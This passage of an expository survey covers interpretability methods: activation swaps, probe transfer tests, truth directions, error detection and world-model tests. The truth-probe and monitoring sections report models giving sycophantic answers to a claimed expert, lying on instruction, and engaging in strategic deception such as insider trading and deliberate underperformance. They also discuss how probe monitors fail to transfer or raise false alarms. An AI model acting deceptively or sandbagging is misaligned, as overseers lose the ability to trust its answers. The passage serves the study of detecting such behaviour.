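Restricting φ to linear maps removes this problem but can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. There is no agreed way to choose a compromise. In one encouraging result, the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. Researchers can therefore ask whether a trained network needs a simpler map than an untrained copy, instead of whether some map works.

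Even a linear swap can be too easy to pass. If R has as many directions as the vector has entries, the swap replaces the whole vector, and near the end of the network that will usually produce the donor's next token whatever the vector represents. Wu and colleagues similarly point out that a hypothesized algorithm that simply returns the donor's answer describes any place the answer passes through. The main swaps in Gemma are open to this objection because the predicted result is the donor's answer, though the small number of directions and the random controls make them more informative. The mixture experiment largely avoids the objection because the answer, 57, came from neither donor.

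Several algorithms may also fit the results equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) questions whether such explanations are unique. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless researchers have compared it with plausible alternatives that predict different answers.

### Vectors the network never produces

A swap combines parts of two real vectors, but the result may not resemble any real vector. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If all the vectors for one class lie within a circle of radius r around the class average, then combining the first coordinate of a vector at (r, 0) with the second coordinate of one at (0, r), both measured from the average, gives (r, r). This vector is r√2 from the average, so it lies outside the circle. Enough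 swaps will produce vectors outside nearly every shape except a box aligned with the swapped axes.

They also found such departures in practice with three common methods, including a version of DAS applied to a 7-billion-parameter language model. Steering can go further, because some experiments multiply a feature's natural value by up to 15.

An edit that moves activations outside their natural distribution isn't always harmful. In the two-entry network, the correct swap gives (0.75, 0.25), while an actual number that is even and large gives (1.25, 0.25), but the difference doesn't matter because the network uses only the signs. Adding v to a vector h also has no effect on the output of a weight matrix W if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. The edit is harmful in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, where it gives the second value a size it never has in a real run. A harmful edit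 can also change behavior that the researcher didn't test. Whether a departure from the natural distribution matters therefore depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

Grant and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to DAS training for edited vectors that depart from natural ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy. In small synthetic tasks, a modified version of the penalty also made swaps work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present this as a first step because the penalty discourages harmless departures as much as harmful ones.

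*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains why a more selective solution is difficult. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful swaps work for the right reason, so there are no labeled examples for testing a detector. For now, the practical options are to keep edits close to natural vectors and to check several behaviors after each edit.

### Controls for a swap

A successful swap shows that the later layers respond to the value in the chosen directions as the hypothesis predicts. It doesn't show that only these directions carry the value, or show how the earlier layers computed it. When Gemma repeats a number from the prompt, its 13 hidden directions contain much the same pattern as when it calculates that number. The swap experiments therefore show how Gemma represents an answer it is about to write, but very little about how it adds.

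As with ablation, the most basic control uses random directions. For a swap, these should come from the part of the space where the vectors vary, as in the Gemma experiments, because vectors in a large space hardly vary along most directions, and swapping those would do nothing. For steering, the random push should have the same length as the real one. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, pushed the small model Qwen 3.5-2B along a direction that separates English from Chinese. The output was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% after an equally strong push in a random direction.

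Researchers also need to test on values that weren't used in the search. New arithmetic problems aren't enough if their answers appeared in training, since R may have learned something specific to each answer. The test on the hidden directions in Gemma only partly meets this standard, because the researchers withheld 20 answers when they aligned the conditions but had all 100 available when they learned the subspaces.

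Repeating the whole search on a network with random weights shows how much the search can achieve when the network has learned nothing. The map should also be as simple as the hypothesis allows. In Gemma, the rotation with a single scale recovers slightly less than the unrestricted linear map, but it is more informative because it has far less freedom to fit a relationship that isn't there.

For the number embeddings, a researcher could swap the last digit of 285 into 437, so that the model treats the number as 435. Asked for 437 + 120, the model should then answer 555. This differs from both the base answer, 557, and the donor answer, 405, so the model could not pass the test by copying either one. Swapping only along the directions in which the last-digit averages differ, of which there are at most nine, would show directly whether the model uses the pattern behind the peak.

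## Whether the structure carries over to new data and tasks

A successful probe or swap shows that a direction works on inputs like those used to find it. In a *transfer test*, researchers fit a probe under one condition, apply it unchanged under another, and compare it with a probe refitted under the second condition.

| Unchanged probe | Refitted probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | the direction carries over |
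| fails | works | the property is readable along a different direction |
| far below chance | works | the probe reads something that is reversed in the new condition |
| fails | fails | no linear probe can read the property there |

The refitted probe is what separates a direction that has shifted from information that is missing. It splits the total loss of accuracy into two parts:

A_old − A_unchanged = (A_old − A_refitted) + (A_refitted − A_unchanged)

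In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a language model's next move while it reasoned about a grid maze. At the positions in the reasoning where the model was most disposed to produce direction words, the probe was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The same probe was right 60.9% of the time at random positions, and a probe refitted there was right 65.5% of the time. So of the 19.1 percentage points lost, 14.5 reflect moves that were harder to read at random positions, and 4.6 reflect a change in the direction that encodes the moves.

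Random splits can hide such losses. Suppose a model answers each question 20 times, and for each question either 90% of the answers are right or 90% are wrong. If answers to the same question land in both the training and test sets, a probe can score 90% by identifying the question and predicting whichever result was more common for it in training. The same probe would do no better than chance on new questions.

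The number embeddings have a milder version of this problem. When Fu and colleagues test their probe on 437, its training set usually contains 427 and 447. Leaving out all the numbers from 400 to 499 would be a harder test. Barenholtz ran this harder kind of test by holding out continents, and Kutluozen and colleagues did so by changing the cartoon style.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

A truth probe predicts from a hidden vector whether a statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) describe the dispute over how well such probes generalize. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found evidence of a truth direction that generalizes across topics and sentence structures, but Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that an earlier set of truth classifiers failed on negated statements. Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) then proposed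 that truth occupies two dimensions, one of which changes sign when a statement is negated.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, let p be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and let the hidden vector be

h = (a·t, b·t·p)

For sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", the product t·p just indicates whether the city is in the country, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe fitted to the difference between true and false affirmative statements has the direction (a, b). On negated statements, its score is

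a·(a·t) + b·(−b·t) = (a² − b²)·t

The probe therefore transfers if a is larger than b, does no better than chance if they are equal, and gets every answer backward if b is larger. A probe fitted to both kinds of statement uses only the first entry and works unless a is zero.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found all of this except the exact tie. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was nearly perfect on new ones. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probe transferred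 well.

The early probe probably detected an association between city and country, which could come from word statistics alone. Bürger and colleagues' account seems right for the layer they chose, but as Poulis and colleagues argue, the model is in transition at that layer.

Even in later layers, the probes failed on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on these sentences, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Truth was therefore still readable, but along a different direction, perhaps because a model can check a list of two without counting. Results were worse for equations with three operations. With one prompt, even a probe trained on these equations reached only 0.59. The harder statements were also longer, so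 difficulty may not be the only cause.

Transfer also depended on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was correct, probes trained on equations with two operations transferred to simple factual statements with an average AUROC of 0.96. Without the question, the probes transferred poorly.

### One truth direction or several

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether probes transfer across five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes had an AUROC above 0.95 within each domain and transferred well among these five.

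The same probes reached only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model answered a science question, then switched to a different answer preferred by a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as the lies because they broke the instruction. A probe trained on this second kind scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary domains, so it had partly learned ordinary truth with the sign reversed.

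A more charitable explanation of the first failure is that a model that switches its answer after an expert disagrees may be deferring to the expert, and so need not represent the new answer as false. A probe trained on these cases could then succeed by detecting deference. Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on ordinary truth did better on this task in the base model (0.74) than in the chat version (0.62), so training the model as an assistant seems to have made its representations of ordinary truth and of these cases less alike.

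A probe trained on all the domains at once did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that domain-general truth directions exist and that narrower training fails to find them. This is correct if "general" only means that one direction works in every domain, but the model need not have a single variable for truth. Suppose the hidden vector is (t, 0) for facts and (0, t) for sycophantic answers, where t encodes truth. The direction (1, 1) separates true from false in both domains, even though each domain uses a different component of the vector. Training on all domains but one and testing on the last would be a better test of whether the domains share a variable.

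The steering results also raise some doubt. Moving activations along domain-specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while moving them along the general direction made it slightly worse.

To predict which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the weights w_A and w_B of probes from two domains with

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If w_B is nearly perfect there, a probe whose scores agree with it must do well too.

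The formula does show why ordinary angles between probes can mislead. If the second entry of a vector never varies, probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) rank all inputs identically, even though they point in nearly opposite directions. So when Poulis and colleagues found that probes from different prompts were nearly perpendicular, that was weaker evidence than the probes' transfer scores.

### Detecting a model's own mistakes

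A more practical task is to detect when a model's own answer is wrong. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained small neural-network probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them unchanged to two other question sets. Ordinary probes predicted whether an answer was correct. The new probes instead predicted whether the word "True" or "False", added after the answer, was right. The table gives the AUROC of the new probes, with that of the ordinary probes in parentheses.

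| Model | TriviaQA (training source) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 (0.77) | 0.74 (0.65) | 0.65 (0.54) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.71 (0.69) | 0.68 (0.64) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 (0.62) | 0.68 (0.61) | 0.57 (0.59) |

The new probes transferred better in five of six cases. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to their labels, which they balanced so that features of the answer alone, such as its length, can't predict them. But a nonlinear probe can still combine length with the added word, "True" or "False". If short answers are usually right, then "True" after a short answer and "False" after a long one are usually right too, so this shortcut predicts the label as well as length did before.

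The better transfer may instead come from the added word, which could lead the model to evaluate its answer, much like the question Poulis and colleagues put in their prompts. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge changing both the labels and the token where they read the vector. Adding the word for both kinds of probe would separate the two effects.

The need to combine the word with the answer's correctness may also explain part of nonlinear probes' advantage over linear ones. Since all the probes were trained on TriviaQA, their low scores on PopQA don't show whether the information was missing or had moved. One experiment on Gemma suggests that some of the information lies in minor directions. Keeping only the leading 64 of 2,304 directions preserved 85% of the above-chance performance on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA.

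A probe that monitors a deployed model is trained on examples from other sources, so it has to transfer to every conversation it monitors. Ying and colleagues found that their probes transferred to some but not all tests of strategic deception, which included insider trading and deliberately poor performance. These studies used benchmarks and constructed datasets, so they don't show how often a monitor would be wrong in real use.

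A monitor also needs a fixed threshold for raising an alarm, so a good AUROC is not enough. If every score rises by the same amount in a new setting, the AUROC stays the same but false alarms increase. False alarms are a bigger problem when lies are rare. If one answer in a thousand is a lie and a monitor catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, only about one in twelve of its alarms will be correct.

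### Geometric relations that models don't report

A property can also be readable on new inputs without appearing in the model's own answers. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) studied this with engineering sketches written as text. Each sketch listed lines, circles and other shapes with their coordinates, but not the relations between them. A linear probe assigned a pair of shapes one of eight labels, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint. The researchers then asked the model to complete the text "Constraint(Ei,Ej) =" with one of the same labels.

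They kept all pairs from a sketch on the same side of the training split and compared eight pretrained models with randomly initialized copies. They measured macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false positives for each label and then averages over the labels.

| What predicts the relation | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.125 |
| Linear classifier on the raw coordinates | 0.372 |
| Decision trees on the raw coordinates | 0.697 |
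| Linear probe, random weights | 0.475 to 0.546 |
| Linear probe, pretrained weights | 0.678 to 0.720 |
| The model's own answer, without examples | 0.028 to 0.344 |

Decision trees can recover the relations from the coordinates alone, but pretraining made the relations much easier to decode with a linear probe. Pretraining made little difference for a second property, whether a whole sketch had too few, enough or too many constraints. Probes for this property scored 0.718 to 0.739 on pretrained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on random ones.

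On the same test pairs, the probes scored 0.38 to 0.69 higher than the models' own answers. Part of the gap came from the models' bias toward certain labels; Mistral-7B, for example, answered "Coincident" for 99.8% of pairs. Correcting for this bias raised the models' scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380.

The comparison also favors the probes because they were trained on thousands of labeled pairs, while the models had none. To address this, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 400 labeled pairs with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the network. The models' answers then scored 0.637 to 0.699, slightly better than linear probes trained on the same pairs (0.611 to 0.627). Decision trees trained on those pairs scored at most 0.484. The pretrained representations were therefore useful to the models, which mainly needed training on the task. But fine-tuning may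 also have changed the representations, so this doesn't prove that the original ones only lacked a connection to the output.

The interventions give little evidence about what the models used. Restoring a corrupted shape's original activation often restored the probe's prediction, but that test didn't measure the model's answer. Pushing activations from one label's average toward another's produced the intended answer at most 7% of the time, no more often than pushing them in random directions.

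### What a model falls back on when it learns something new

Fine-tuning can test whether structure is usable. If a network has organized its inputs around an underlying state, it should learn new functions of that state from few examples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a transformer trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model predicted the next positions with an R² above 0.9999.

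They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1% of the true forces in the solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 other systems and searched for formulas that matched its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. A comparison model, which directly received the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, recovered the correct law every time.

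This comparison may be too strict a test for the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's own mass, which barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a model given only positions can hardly infer that mass. But mass doesn't explain the failure within the solar system, because each planet's mass is constant and the training examples included forces.

Vafa and colleagues ran a more general version of the test on the board game Othello. They assigned random labels to board positions and fine-tuned models on a few examples. They then checked whether move sequences that lead to the same board got the same prediction, and whether sequences that lead to different boards usually got different ones. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining had not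 helped.

Linear probes can read the board from Othello networks almost perfectly, but the networks are much worse at learning new tasks that depend on the board, probably because predicting moves doesn't require the whole board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the board, the wrong boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones. Models with better fine-tuning scores were also better at learning new functions of the board, such as which color has more pieces.

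*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit result came from the model's design choices. The transformer of Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented them with unrelated tokens, so it had to learn which bins were neighbors. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the embeddings with an R² of only 0.86, and this imprecision makes it hard to compute distances and therefore forces.

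Liu and colleagues instead gave new transformers continuous coordinates, with some noise added during training. The amount of context then determined what the probes could read:

| Probe target | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | R² ≈ 0.999 | R² ≈ 0.9 |
| Shape of the ellipse | R² ≈ 0.9 | R² ≈ 0.998 |

A model with a long context can fit an ellipse to past positions and extend it, as Kepler might have done, while a model that sees only two positions has to compute the next step from those, as in Newton's mechanics. The long-context models also predicted orbits better, so ordinary training does little to favor representing forces.

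This makes a convincing case that accurate prediction doesn't determine what a network represents. It doesn't completely answer Vafa and colleagues, because Liu and colleagues used probes rather than fine-tuning. Force is a simple function of the current position, so a probe can read it from a network that doesn't rely on it when learning a new task. Fine-tuning the two-position model on forces from a few orbits would directly test whether that model does.

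### Learning addition from different number embeddings

Fu and colleagues tested whether readable digits help with arithmetic by fine-tuning two transformers on addition: the original and the one trained on resampled numbers, which has the same peaks but no readable last digits. They fine-tuned both on numbers with up to six and up to nine digits, and measured loss and accuracy on 5,000 problems. The original model learned markedly faster in both cases.

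This shows that the peaks alone don't give a model the same advantage, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separable digits. Resampling also removed everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, including their order, their typical sizes and any worked sums. The original model may also have learned in its later layers how to relate one number to another.

A cleaner test would take two copies of the original model, erase the linearly readable last digit from one copy's embeddings and equally large but unrelated components from the other's, then fine-tune both with their embeddings frozen. If the copy without the readable digits learned more slowly, their loss would be the likely cause. Fu and colleagues' other altered corpora could also help. Their interpretation would gain support if learning speed rises with κ across all ten networks, though other number knowledge probably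 rises with κ as well.

### New combinations of familiar features

A probe can fail on new data even if the network still encodes features in the same way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) explains how superposition can cause this. Each activation vector is still a sum of overlapping feature directions, but a boundary that is linear in the features may not be linear in the vector.

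For example, suppose three on-or-off features share a plane, with directions a = (3, 0), b = (−3, 2) and c = (2, 3). A probe for a is trained only on examples with at most one active feature. It can classify these perfectly by checking whether the first entry minus the second is above 1.5. But when a and b are active together, the vector is (0, 2), and the probe wrongly classifies a as off.

Refitting the linear probe doesn't help here, because the point (0, 2) lies inside the triangle formed by (0, 0), b and c. Feature a is off at all three corners, and no straight line can separate a point inside a triangle from all of its corners. The information is still there, because no other combination of the three features gives (0, 2). A decoder given the three directions can find which of them add up to the vector. So a property may still be present in a linear code even when both the unchanged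 and the refitted linear probe fail.

*Sparse coding* performs this kind of search separately for each vector, looking for a small set of features that explains it. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a fixed encoder, which is faster but less exact. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that the fixed encoder makes sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations of features, and that more training data doesn't fix the problem. Sparse coding first requires learning the correct feature directions, which they consider the main open problem, based partly on experiments with activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

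In a simple test of this kind on number embeddings, a researcher could leave out the ten numbers that end in 37, from 37 to 937, train a last-digit probe on the rest, and test it on those ten. The training set would still include many numbers with a 3 in the tens place and many that end in 7, but none with both. Repeating this for all 100 two-digit endings would show whether the probe decodes the last digit independently of the digit before it.
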